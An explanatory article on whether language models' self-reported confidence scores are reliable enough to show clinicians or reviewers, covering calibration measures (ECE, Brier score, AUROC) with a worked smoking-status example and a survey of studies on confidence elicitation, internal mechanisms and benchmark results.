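# Showing reviewers a language model's self-reported confidence: reliability, thresholds and the alternative of withholding uncertain outputs

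## What a confidence score is and what can be done with a low one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Hospitals and research groups use these models to summarise medical records, suggest diagnoses and pull facts out of doctors' notes. Some of the answers are wrong, and the wrong ones read as fluently as the right ones. A common remedy is to ask the model to give a number with each answer, usually from 0 to 1, for how likely the answer is to be correct. This number is the model's self-reported confidence. The reviewer is the clinician or researcher who checks the answer and is responsible for what follows. The system may show the reviewer the number, or act on it first.

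A language model writes its confidence score the same way it writes the rest of its text, so answers marked 0.9 aren't guaranteed to be right nine times in ten. To find out how often they are right, someone has to check a batch of them and count the correct ones.

Researchers often need to know a patient's smoking status, for example, but medical records tend to give it in free text. In *Natural language processing and machine learning to enable automatic extraction and classification*, Caccamisi, Jørgensen and colleagues (2020) trained 32 predictive models to find it in Swedish records, using 85,000 labelled sentences. A general-purpose language model can now attempt the same job from written instructions. *CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for a prostate cancer study at University College London Hospitals, instructs a model to read clinic letters and return 0 for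 a patient who never smoked, 1 for a former smoker and 2 for a current smoker. The model must return an empty value if the letter does not mention smoking, and it must copy out the words that support each answer.

Suppose a system of this kind also asks the model for a confidence score. One patient's letter states that he gave up smoking in 2009, and the model returns "former smoker" with a confidence of 0.97. For another patient, the only relevant note reads "quit? per wife", and the model returns "former smoker" with a confidence of 0.55. The wife may have said that her husband had quit and the doctor doubted it, or the doctor may have meant to ask her. The note contains words that support the answer, so requiring a quotation would not stop it, and the low score is the only warning.

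Even a high score has a narrow meaning. *GeneReL*, which describes a platform that uses a language model to collect published relationships between genes, cautions that its confidence levels measure how definitely a source made a claim and how faithfully the model extracted it, not whether the claim is biologically true. Similarly, a score of 0.97 for the patient who gave up in 2009 applies only to what the letter says, and he may have started again since.

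### Showing, flagging and withholding

A system that receives 0.55 beside "former smoker" can show the answer with its score, flag it for checking, or withhold it.

| Handling | What the smoking field contains | What is left to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Show | Former smoker (0.55) | Decide whether 0.55 is low enough to open the note |
| Flag | Former smoker, with a mark: "check note" | Open the note, then confirm or correct the answer |
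| Withhold | Nothing, or "no reliable answer" | Notice the gap and find the answer in the note or from the patient |

Showing an uncertain answer with its score loses no information, but it requires the reviewer's attention. An answer scored 0.55 appears in the same place and the same type as the next patient's answer scored 0.97, so the reviewer has to notice the difference and know how reliable a score of 0.55 is. A hurried reviewer may accept a wrong answer despite the low score printed beside it.

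Flagging takes part of that decision away from the reviewer, because it needs a threshold score below which the system treats an answer differently. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) tested a version of this for emergency medicine. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each note and returned a status (present, absent or unknown), a supporting quotation and a confidence for every fact that a clinical risk score required. Ordinary program code then worked out the patient's risk category. If a fact was critical to that category and its confidence, after a statistical correction, fell below 0.9, the system asked the clinician to confirm it. Over 1,200 synthetic cases with a simulated clinician, the rule led to about 18 requests and caught nine errors, which is a good yield per request. But the model had made few errors without the rule, so accuracy rose only from 99.4% to 99.7%,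 a gain too small to tell from chance.

*Automating data extraction in meta-research* (Simsa, Buts and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that when models extract facts from scientific papers, a person should check any field where two models disagree or where the confidence is below a preset level such as 0.85.

Withholding removes the answer altogether. In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, a model judged whether reports of clinical trials contained the items listed in a reporting guideline, and graded its confidence in each judgment. It graded 804,593 of its 886,788 judgments "high" and the other 82,195 "medium", and never used "low". Measured against reference labels, the high judgments had an F1 score of 0.95 and the medium ones 0.31. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false finds. The researchers dropped the medium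 judgments from all later analyses.

Losing a tenth of the data is tolerable in a statistical study, but a clinician treating a particular patient may find a blank field hard to interpret. A blank smoking field could mean that the notes never mention smoking, that the model missed the mention, or that the system hid an uncertain answer. In *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026), two nuclear-medicine physicians checked 7,326 fields that an extraction system had filled in or left empty for 99 lymphoma patients. Of the 2,886 empty fields, 92 should have held a value. The system had returned nothing for those 92, and a rule that also hides low-scoring answers would add more such blanks.

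The harm a blank field does depends on how later steps treat it. Smoking is one input to the HEART score, which sorts patients with chest pain into low, moderate and high risk. If software reads an empty smoking field as "does not smoke", a smoker can end up in a lower category. Vera Zúñiga measured this kind of error across six clinical calculators. One version of the pipeline treated every undocumented finding as normal, and it put 8.5% of the synthetic patients in a lower-risk category than the true one. The rate was 0.1% for the version that kept "unknown" separate and asked about it where it mattered.

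A withheld answer therefore needs its own visible label. In Huang and colleagues' design, if a text search cannot find the model's supporting quotation in the letter, the value becomes empty and the case gets a flag. Their trigger is a failed search, but the same treatment would work for low confidence.

A prompt can also let the model leave a field open. Simsa and colleagues told five models to write "check" instead of guessing. With the same instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 0.6% of fields and GPT-5 mini for 11.0%. GPT-5 mini still got 9.3% of fields wrong. Letting a model abstain evidently doesn't remove the need to know how reliable its doubts are.

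### Calibration and discrimination

A reviewer who sees a score of 0.95 will probably take it to mean that about 95 in 100 such answers are right, so a score shown to reviewers has to match how often the answers are right. If the score is used only in a rule that flags or withholds answers, it is enough that wrong answers mostly score lower than right ones. The designer can then set the threshold at the score below which wrong answers become common, whatever that score is.

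Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it marks 0.8 are correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines perfect calibration as Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C*) = *C*, where *C* is the stated confidence and *Z* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration matters in clinical use because, as Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024) observe in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, a 20% probability of pneumonia may mean something very different to a clinician from a 90% probability. Their example concerns the probability of a disease, not of an answer being right, but the same difference matters to a reviewer deciding whether to rely on an extraction.

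Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It has nothing to do with whether the values are true.

A score can be well calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers, and it can discriminate without being well calibrated. If a model is right 77.5% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.775, its calibration is perfect but the score doesn't help find the errors. If a model instead gave all its correct answers 0.60 and all its wrong answers 0.55, the scores would be badly calibrated, but a threshold between them would catch every error. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that discrimination depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged.

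Three measures recur in the research. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into *B* groups, or bins, by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n_b* is the number in group *b*, acc(*b*) is the share of that group's answers that are correct, and conf(*b*) is their average stated confidence. The best possible value is zero.

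The Brier score skips the grouping. It takes each answer's confidence *c*, subtracts the outcome *z* (1 or 0), squares the difference and averages:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

Zero is again best. Squaring makes confident errors expensive: a wrong answer at 0.95 costs 0.9025, and a wrong answer at 0.60 costs 0.36.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The simplest way to understand it is to pair every correct answer with every wrong one and ask how often the correct one has the higher score. Ties get half credit under the rule set out in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026):

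$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

### A worked example with 1,000 extractions

The figures in this example are invented. The smoking-status system has processed 1,000 notes, the model used only three confidence values, and clinicians have checked every answer.

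| Stated confidence | Extractions | Correct | Wrong | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 700 | 595 | 105 | 85% | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 130 | 70 | 65% | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.10 |
| All (mean 0.885) | 1,000 | 775 | 225 | 77.5% | 0.11 |

Overall accuracy is 775 / 1,000, or 77.5%. The mean stated confidence is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.885, or 88.5%. Researchers call this 11-point excess of confidence over accuracy overconfidence.

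For the ECE, multiply each group's gap by its share of the extractions:

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.11

The result equals the difference between the two averages only because the model is overconfident in all three groups. If it were overconfident in one group and underconfident in another, the averages could match while the ECE stayed well above zero.

For the Brier score, add up the squared errors:

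- At 0.95, the 595 correct answers cost 0.05² = 0.0025 each and the 105 wrong ones 0.95² = 0.9025 each, for a total of 96.25.
- At 0.80, the 130 correct answers cost 0.04 each and the 70 wrong ones 0.64 each, for a total of 50.
- At 0.60, the 50 correct answers cost 0.16 each and the 50 wrong ones 0.36 each, for a total of 26.

The sum is 172.25, and dividing by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.172. More than half of the score comes from the 105 confident mistakes.

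For AUROC, 775 correct and 225 wrong answers make 174,375 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 595 × (70 + 50) + 130 × 50 = 77,900 pairs, and the two scores tie in 595 × 105 + 130 × 70 + 50 × 50 = 74,075. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (77,900 + 37,037.5) / 174,375, or about 0.66. Ties account for much of the weakness. The model used only three scores and gave the highest to 70% of its answers, 595 of them correct and 105 wrong, so the score often cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one.

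Changing the scores while leaving the 1,000 answers alone shows what each measure responds to.

| Scores attached to the same answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated: 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.172 | 0.66 |
| 0.775 for every answer | 0 | 0.174 | 0.50 |
| Each group's observed accuracy: 0.85, 0.65, 0.50 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.66 |
| 0.60 if correct, 0.55 if wrong | 0.43 | 0.192 | 1.00 |

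The constant score has a perfect ECE but is useless for finding errors. The score that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score of the four. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* recommends the Brier score because it is harder to game than ECE, but the Brier score can also mislead.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the Brier score is useful because it reaches its minimum only when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies. Its drawback is that it combines calibration and discrimination into one figure.

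The Murphy decomposition splits the Brier score into miscalibration, minus resolution, plus a term for how mixed the outcomes are. Miscalibration is the weighted average of the squared gaps, 0.0125 in the example. Resolution is the weighted average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall 77.5%, here 0.0146, and it grows as the confidence score sorts answers into groups of more different quality. The last term is 0.775 × 0.225 = 0.1744. Together they give 0.172 again. The confidence score barely beats the constant because its overstatement raises the Brier score almost as much as its sorting lowers it.

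Real models show the same split between calibration and resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared self-reported confidence with two alternatives: agreement among a model's repeated answers, and a signal read from inside the model. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 respectively, too close to rank. This comparison is rough because each ECE came from a different set of questions. Agreement among repeated answers, however, had more than twice the resolution of self-reported confidence.

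Simsa and colleagues found a still clearer case when they had five models extract 18 facts from each of 43 psychology papers. GPT-5.2's average confidence of 0.911 closely matched its accuracy of 91.0%, but only because its excessive caution at low and middling scores offset its overconfidence at the top. Its AUROC was 0.63. Its Brier score was 0.086, worse than the 0.082 it would have received by giving every answer a confidence of 0.910. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, with an AUROC of 0.77 and a Brier score of 0.064, against 0.069 for the equivalent constant.

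### What a system's designer has to decide

A designer first has to test whether the confidence score is informative for the model and notes at hand. This requires a set of answers that people have checked, with calibration and discrimination measured separately. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which concerns medical prediction models in general, advises against relying on measures that combine the two. If AUROC is close to 0.5, the score barely separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and no threshold will make it useful.

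If the score ranks answers usefully, the designer must choose a cutoff. In the worked example, a cutoff of 0.7 would affect only the 100 extractions at 0.60, half of which are correct. A higher cutoff would catch more errors, but it would also send more correct answers for checking, or hide them.

It is also not yet known whether the number helps reviewers. Clinicians do ask for something like it. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, worked with seven cancer research teams on a tool for extracting facts from patient notes. One researcher wanted the tool to mark automatically which extractions were correct, and others proposed confidence ratings, though Sivaraman and colleagues warn that these tend to be unreliable. Testing whether such a rating would help those researchers catch more errors requires an experiment with reviewers, because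 ECE and AUROC only compare the model's numbers with an answer key.

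## Where the model's number comes from and how it fares on general tests

A system can attach a confidence score to an answer such as "former smoker" in four ways. It can ask the model for a number along with the answer, ask for one afterwards in a separate request, read the probability the model assigned to the answer when generating it, or repeat the question and count how often the model gives the same answer. Only the first two produce self-reported confidence, but most tests compare it with the other two.

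### Four ways to obtain a score

To get the number with the answer, the prompt requests both in one reply. For smoking status it might read:

> Read the note below. Report the patient's smoking status as never, former or current. Then give the chance that this status is right, from 0 (certainly wrong) to 100 (certainly right). Reply in JSON with the fields "status" and "confidence".

Software then picks the number out of the reply and divides it by 100. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt of this kind for multiple-choice questions. The prompt also explained that 100 means certainty, 50 means a coin flip, and 25 means a blind guess among four options.

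To get the number afterwards, the system fixes the answer first and sends a second request:

> Here is a note, followed by a proposed smoking status: "former". How likely is the proposed status to be correct? Reply only with a number between 0 and 1.

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) added a confidence question after each finished answer. This requires an extra request, but the answer cannot change while the model produces its confidence number.

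Token probability needs no question about confidence at all, only an answer short enough to measure:

> Read the note below. What is the patient's smoking status? A: never smoked. B: former smoker. C: current smoker. Reply with one letter.

Before a model outputs a token, which is a word or a piece of one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose it gives B 0.54, C 0.18 and A 0.08, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over tokens that are not options, such as "The". The system can use the 0.54 as it stands, or it can divide by the total for the three letters:

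$$\frac{P(\text{B})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})+P(\text{C})}=\frac{0.54}{0.80}=0.675$$

Researchers report both versions under the same name. When Karmakar and Chatterjee switched from one to the other across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the expected calibration error (ECE) changed by 0.149 on average. Many commercial models don't expose their token probabilities, which is one reason self-reported confidence is popular.

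For sample agreement, the system sends an ordinary question several times with the model's random sampling switched on:

> Read the note below. Reply only with the patient's smoking status: never, former or current.

If four of five replies are "former" and one is "current", the score for "former" is 0.8. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used five runs on yes-or-no questions, so the majority answer could only score 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. The method also takes five requests instead of one.

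The idea of asking a model about its own reliability goes back to four papers, summarised in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models can sometimes evaluate their own answers, and Lin, Hilton and Evans found that a model can be trained to express calibrated uncertainty in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that asking instruction-tuned models for their confidence could work better than using token probabilities. But Xiong and colleagues found the same year that the models they tested were overconfident, that the numbers changed a good deal with the prompt, and that no way of asking was best everywhere.

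### How a model computes the number it writes

Those papers left it unclear whether a model's stated number just restates its token probability. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of values for that token, called activations. If a model's files are public, researchers can read the activations, overwrite them and see how the output changes.

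In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence as it finishes the answer or only when it reaches the request for a rating. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. In one experiment, they copied the model's activations at the line break just after a low-confidence answer and pasted them into the same place after a high-confidence answer to another question. The stated confidence for that second question fell, although the question and answer were unchanged, and it fell by more than in control swaps between two high-confidence questions.

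The researchers then cut connections to the position near the end of the prompt where the model produces its score. Cutting that position's direct connections to the question and answer changed the score in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. With a short prompt, cutting its connection to the line break after the answer changed the score in about 21% of cases. The model had apparently stored an assessment right after the answer and retrieved it when producing the score.

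The assessment drew on more than token probability. Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But the stated confidence was no more accurate than the average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

In smaller models, the link between the activations and what the model writes seems weaker. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one weighted sum of activations tracked how often the model got a question right over repeated attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. Another weighted sum tracked the confidence it stated. The two sets of weights were almost unrelated, as their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 (1 means identical directions and 0 means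 perpendicular). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has usable information about its likely errors but does not use it when stating its confidence.

That conclusion is compatible with what Kumaran and colleagues found, because Miao and Ungar took their activations before the model had answered, while the assessment in Gemma appeared just after the answer. Perpendicular weights also don't prove that two signals are unrelated, since the weighted sums can still rise and fall together over many questions.

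Miao and Ungar also compared ways of asking a model for its confidence. The directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned when the model only rated its confidence, with a similarity reaching +0.26, but opposed when it solved the problem and rated itself in one reply, reaching −0.63. If larger models behaved the same way, this would be a reason to ask for the rating separately.

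Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They collected questions that two models with 3 billion parameters had answered wrongly but confidently. They then replaced each wrong answer with the right one, changed nothing else and asked for the confidence score again. On some questions the score dropped sharply, which meant the model had given its wrong answer a higher score than the correct one. By comparing activations between the two versions, they identified a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. A network containing under 0.6% of the model's internal connections reproduced most of the preference for high scores, and removing it eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference.

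In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) interprets the three papers together as evidence of a readout failure and measures one in Gemma 3 4B. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A measure of the spread of its token probabilities reached 0.701, and a simple classifier trained on its activations reached 0.805. The model's internal computation therefore contained far more information about errors than its stated confidence did. Outside researchers can't examine the internals of large commercial models this way, so they have to test those models' stated confidence directly.

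### Tests on factual and multiple-choice questions

Meyer and colleagues gave 100 questions from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia, to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model stated its confidence once with its answer and again afterwards. It also answered each question three more times so that the researchers could measure agreement with the first answer. They dropped one disputed question, leaving 99.

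| Score | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 | ECE, DeepSeek Flash | ECE, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| Stated afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 | 0.133 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.064 | 0.144 |

These are excellent results for self-reported confidence, but they are based on only nine errors for DeepSeek Flash and eight for Claude Sonnet 5. Each DeepSeek error accounts for a ninth of the pairs behind the AUROC, so moving one error from the lowest confidence score to the highest would lower the AUROC by 0.11. The differences between asking for confidence with the answer and asking for it afterwards are much smaller than that, and they go in opposite directions for the two models. These results don't show the harm that Miao and Ungar saw from asking for both at once.

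Sample agreement is a weak check because repeating a question exposes answers the model is unsure of, but not mistakes it repeats every time. All three extra answers repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

The automatic marking had also counted seven correct answers as wrong, for instance because a reply gave only a surname. Correcting these and dropping the disputed question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 90.9% and Claude's from 88% to 91.9%. Marking a correct, high-confidence answer as wrong makes the model look overconfident, so anyone testing a clinical extraction system should check its apparent confident errors by hand.

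Confidence Bench tests more models on harder questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter test spatial reasoning, a quarter test exact arithmetic, and a quarter ask for a particular word from a well-known text. The rest are close to unanswerable, such as one asking the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered the whole set three times, and one volunteer answered it once, with internet access and a minute per question.

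The last column below, calculated for comparison, is the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to each respondent's accuracy.

| Respondent | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
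| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two best models tie on the Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often, which alone lowers the score. Claude Opus 4.6 made more mistakes but more consistently gave them low confidence. Its confidence therefore improved on the constant by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini and 0.103 for the volunteer. Five models also had a lower ECE than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate of the fifteen, but Gemini's ECE varied enough between runs to make that ranking uncertain.

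Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have had a much better Brier score if it had reported the same confidence for every answer. Nearly all its confidence values were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100, and many of the high ones were for wrong answers. Five of the fifteen models had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and reporting a confidence of 25 each time.

The unanswerable questions probably make this test easier than most. A model can recognise them from their wording and report a confidence of 25, which counts as good calibration even if the model hasn't assessed its particular answer. Most notes in a medical record contain no such cue.

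### Scores bunched near the top

Models use only a small part of the confidence scale. Cacioli's *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) analysed 33 models that had each answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions. The corrected version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces an earlier one that contained scoring errors.

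Bunched scores can still rank answers. The average AUROC across the 33 models was 0.697, so the difference between a 92 and a 98 was often informative. But the useful differences were high on the scale. For 24 of the models, a cutoff at 50 would have caught at most 5% of the wrong answers. With cutoffs between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 of the models separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, though the margin could be very small. At a cutoff of 95, Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of 0.505, where chance is 0.5.

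When most confidence scores share a single value, they also do little to rank right answers above wrong ones. In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnose connection faults from 87 recordings of Wi-Fi traffic. Two experts had reviewed some of the recordings, which brought the total to 104 cases. The model's confidence was exactly 0.95 in 71% of the cases, and the AUROC was 0.57. If right and wrong diagnoses are equally likely to receive 0.95, about half of the pairs that AUROC compares are ties.

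Henry and colleagues built a replacement score from checks on the cited evidence, stability across runs and agreement between models. Its values covered a much wider range, but it did no better, with an AUROC of 0.55 for diagnoses chosen by majority vote. All 104 cases contained a real fault. A single diagnosis confirmed the fault in 81 of them, but a majority vote over nine diagnoses did so in only 30, because the candidates tended to agree on "no issue" or "insufficient evidence". The answers to the trivia questions also sometimes agreed but were wrong.

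The grading study appears to favor self-reported confidence. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues had seven models, from 4 to 120 billion parameters, judge whether students' science answers met the items in a marking scheme. Self-reported confidence had an average ECE of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for sample agreement and 0.235 for token probability.

Most of that advantage comes from how high the other scores were. All five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases, which gives a score of 1.0, so the average agreement score was about 0.97. The grades were right about 74% of the time, and the difference of 0.23 is almost exactly the ECE. Self-reported confidence came closer to the true accuracy because the models wrote somewhat lower numbers, which is little evidence of whether they lowered them for the wrong answers in particular.

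Despite its low ECE, self-reported confidence has a smaller advantage, or none, at ranking grades by how likely they are to be correct. Among the four larger models, its average AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.64 on the three datasets, and token probability did better on two of them. For the chemistry answers, a rule that tolerated 10% errors could have accepted only 3.8% of the larger models' grades without a human check, so a teacher using self-reported confidence would still have had to review nearly all of them.

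### Difficulty, model size and the kind of task

The results range from almost perfect ranking to almost none.

| Task | Model | Correct | AUROC of self-reported confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | 91%, 92% | 0.96, 0.94 | Meyer and colleagues |
| Trivia questions | Gemma 3 4B | 57% | 0.55 | Cacioli, Gemma study |
| Exam questions | 33 models | Varies | 0.50 to 0.81 | Cacioli, screening study |
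| Grading student answers | Four larger models | 74% to 78% | 0.61 to 0.64 | Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues |
| Wi-Fi diagnosis | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 0.57 | Henry and colleagues |

Question difficulty explains much of the overconfidence. A model that writes about 0.9 on every question will look well calibrated on easy material and terribly calibrated on hard material. Karmakar and Chatterjee saw this in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question, the models got 16% to 29% right, and their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence ranged from 0.61 to 0.78, and token probability had a lower ECE for every model. On four easier benchmarks, neither score was consistently better calibrated.

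Models don't always report high confidence on hard questions, though. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked for proofs in theoretical computer science. At its three reasoning settings, Claude Opus 4.8 produced acceptable proofs for only about 2% of 398 problems, yet its calibration error was at most 2.5 percentage points, probably because it gave nearly every proof a very low score. Such scores are close to the model's average success rate but, as the paper notes, don't show that it could identify its few acceptable proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol had up to 18.1% of its proofs accepted, with calibration errors between 4.3 and 11.7 points depending on how much reasoning it could do.

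Mathematicians have also tested one of the strongest models of late 2026 on unsolved problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate its chance of settling each one. They removed unclear entries and problems that already had solutions, which left 87. The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, or about 54 solutions. It solved nine (10.3%), with proofs checked by the proof-checking program Lean.

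Nine of the 87 problems were solved, each giving a new theorem. The model's probability estimates were far off. Their Brier score was 0.351, where lower is better, and writing 50% for every problem would have given 0.25. The estimates were more useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. Four of the 17 problems with estimates of 0.75 or more were solved, compared with five of the other 70.

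The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. A model that selects problems by its own high estimates will pick many that it has overestimated, and the study had no problems with low estimates to balance them. The model also made these estimates before the work began, whereas a score on a smoking status applies to an answer that already exists. Even so, the AUROC was 0.71 at a 10% success rate, compared with 0.57 for Wi-Fi diagnoses that were mostly right, so difficulty alone doesn't determine how well the scores rank successes above failures.

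Model size also matters. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.55 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B and above 0.9 for the two commercial models, although the prompts and the selection of questions differed. In Confidence Bench, the larger model within a family and generation had the lower Brier score. This pattern isn't reliable enough to replace testing a model, however. Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of only 0.566 on the MMLU questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst model in Confidence Bench, was newer than several models that scored better.

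The kind of error may matter as much. A model that doesn't know the answer to a trivia question may have several weak candidates and no strong one, which can lower its confidence. When it makes a mistake in grading or fault diagnosis, it has been given all the material but misjudges it, and there may be nothing to signal this. No study here tests this explanation directly, but two others from autumn 2026 are consistent with it.

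Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested the leading models of six companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on questions about a folder of invented financial documents. The models got 83% to 89% right when given only the relevant documents, and 68% to 81% when given the full folder. Sánchez concludes that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged the age of a text's author. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to being correct or tended to be higher when they were wrong.

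Both tasks resemble chart review more than trivia does, because the model has to draw a conclusion from text it is given. Medical tests, which the next section covers, are therefore a better guide for a clinic than the 0.956 from TriviaQA.

The author-age study also found that average confidence differed widely and consistently from model to model. For example, in a simple chart-reading quiz by Sánchez, Claude Fable 5 was right 97.1% of the time with an average confidence of 89.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3% of the time with an average confidence of 97.8. A reviewer who compared the two confidence averages would put more trust in the less accurate model.

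Newer models' stated confidence may at least be more consistent with their verdicts. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used models to check whether a text was faithful to its source. The stated confidence of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their verdicts better than that of earlier models, although a verdict and a score can agree and both be wrong.

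### Wording and replies without a usable number

Changing the wording of the request can change the confidence score even if the answer stays the same. Meyer and colleagues kept the original answers to their 99 questions and asked for the confidence again in two other ways. One was a paraphrase that used a scale from 0 to 100, and the other asked for the probability that the answer was *incorrect*, which they subtracted from one. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a cutoff of 0.8, so a system that withheld answers below 0.8 would have treated them differently only because of how it asked. Claude Sonnet 5 ran at its provider's default randomness setting, so chance may have caused some of its changes. DeepSeek Flash ran with randomness set to zero, and 4% and 9% of its answers still crossed the cutoff.

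Rewording the prompt changes individual scores more than broad patterns. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a decimal in one run and a percentage in another, and all five small models were overconfident on MMLU-Pro both times. In Cacioli's reanalysis of data on 11 older models, between 19% and 60% of the combinations of model and benchmark failed his screen at a cutoff of 0.9, depending on which of 17 prompting methods the researchers had used. A calibration result therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and a designer who edits the prompt has to measure calibration again.

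Sometimes software cannot find a confidence score in the model's reply. With one phrasing of the original question, Mistral 7B gave a readable score for only 0.2% of the items in a sentiment test and 0.6% in a news-sorting test. With three other phrasings, the share of replies with a readable score ranged from 29% to 100% across all five benchmarks, even though the request for confidence was identical each time. Averaging only the readable scores would have hidden this failure by leaving out the missing ones.

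Refusals cause a similar gap. In Confidence Bench, GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time, and across the models most refusals were on questions that asked for a word from a copyrighted book. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would have inflated the scores of models that refuse hard questions.

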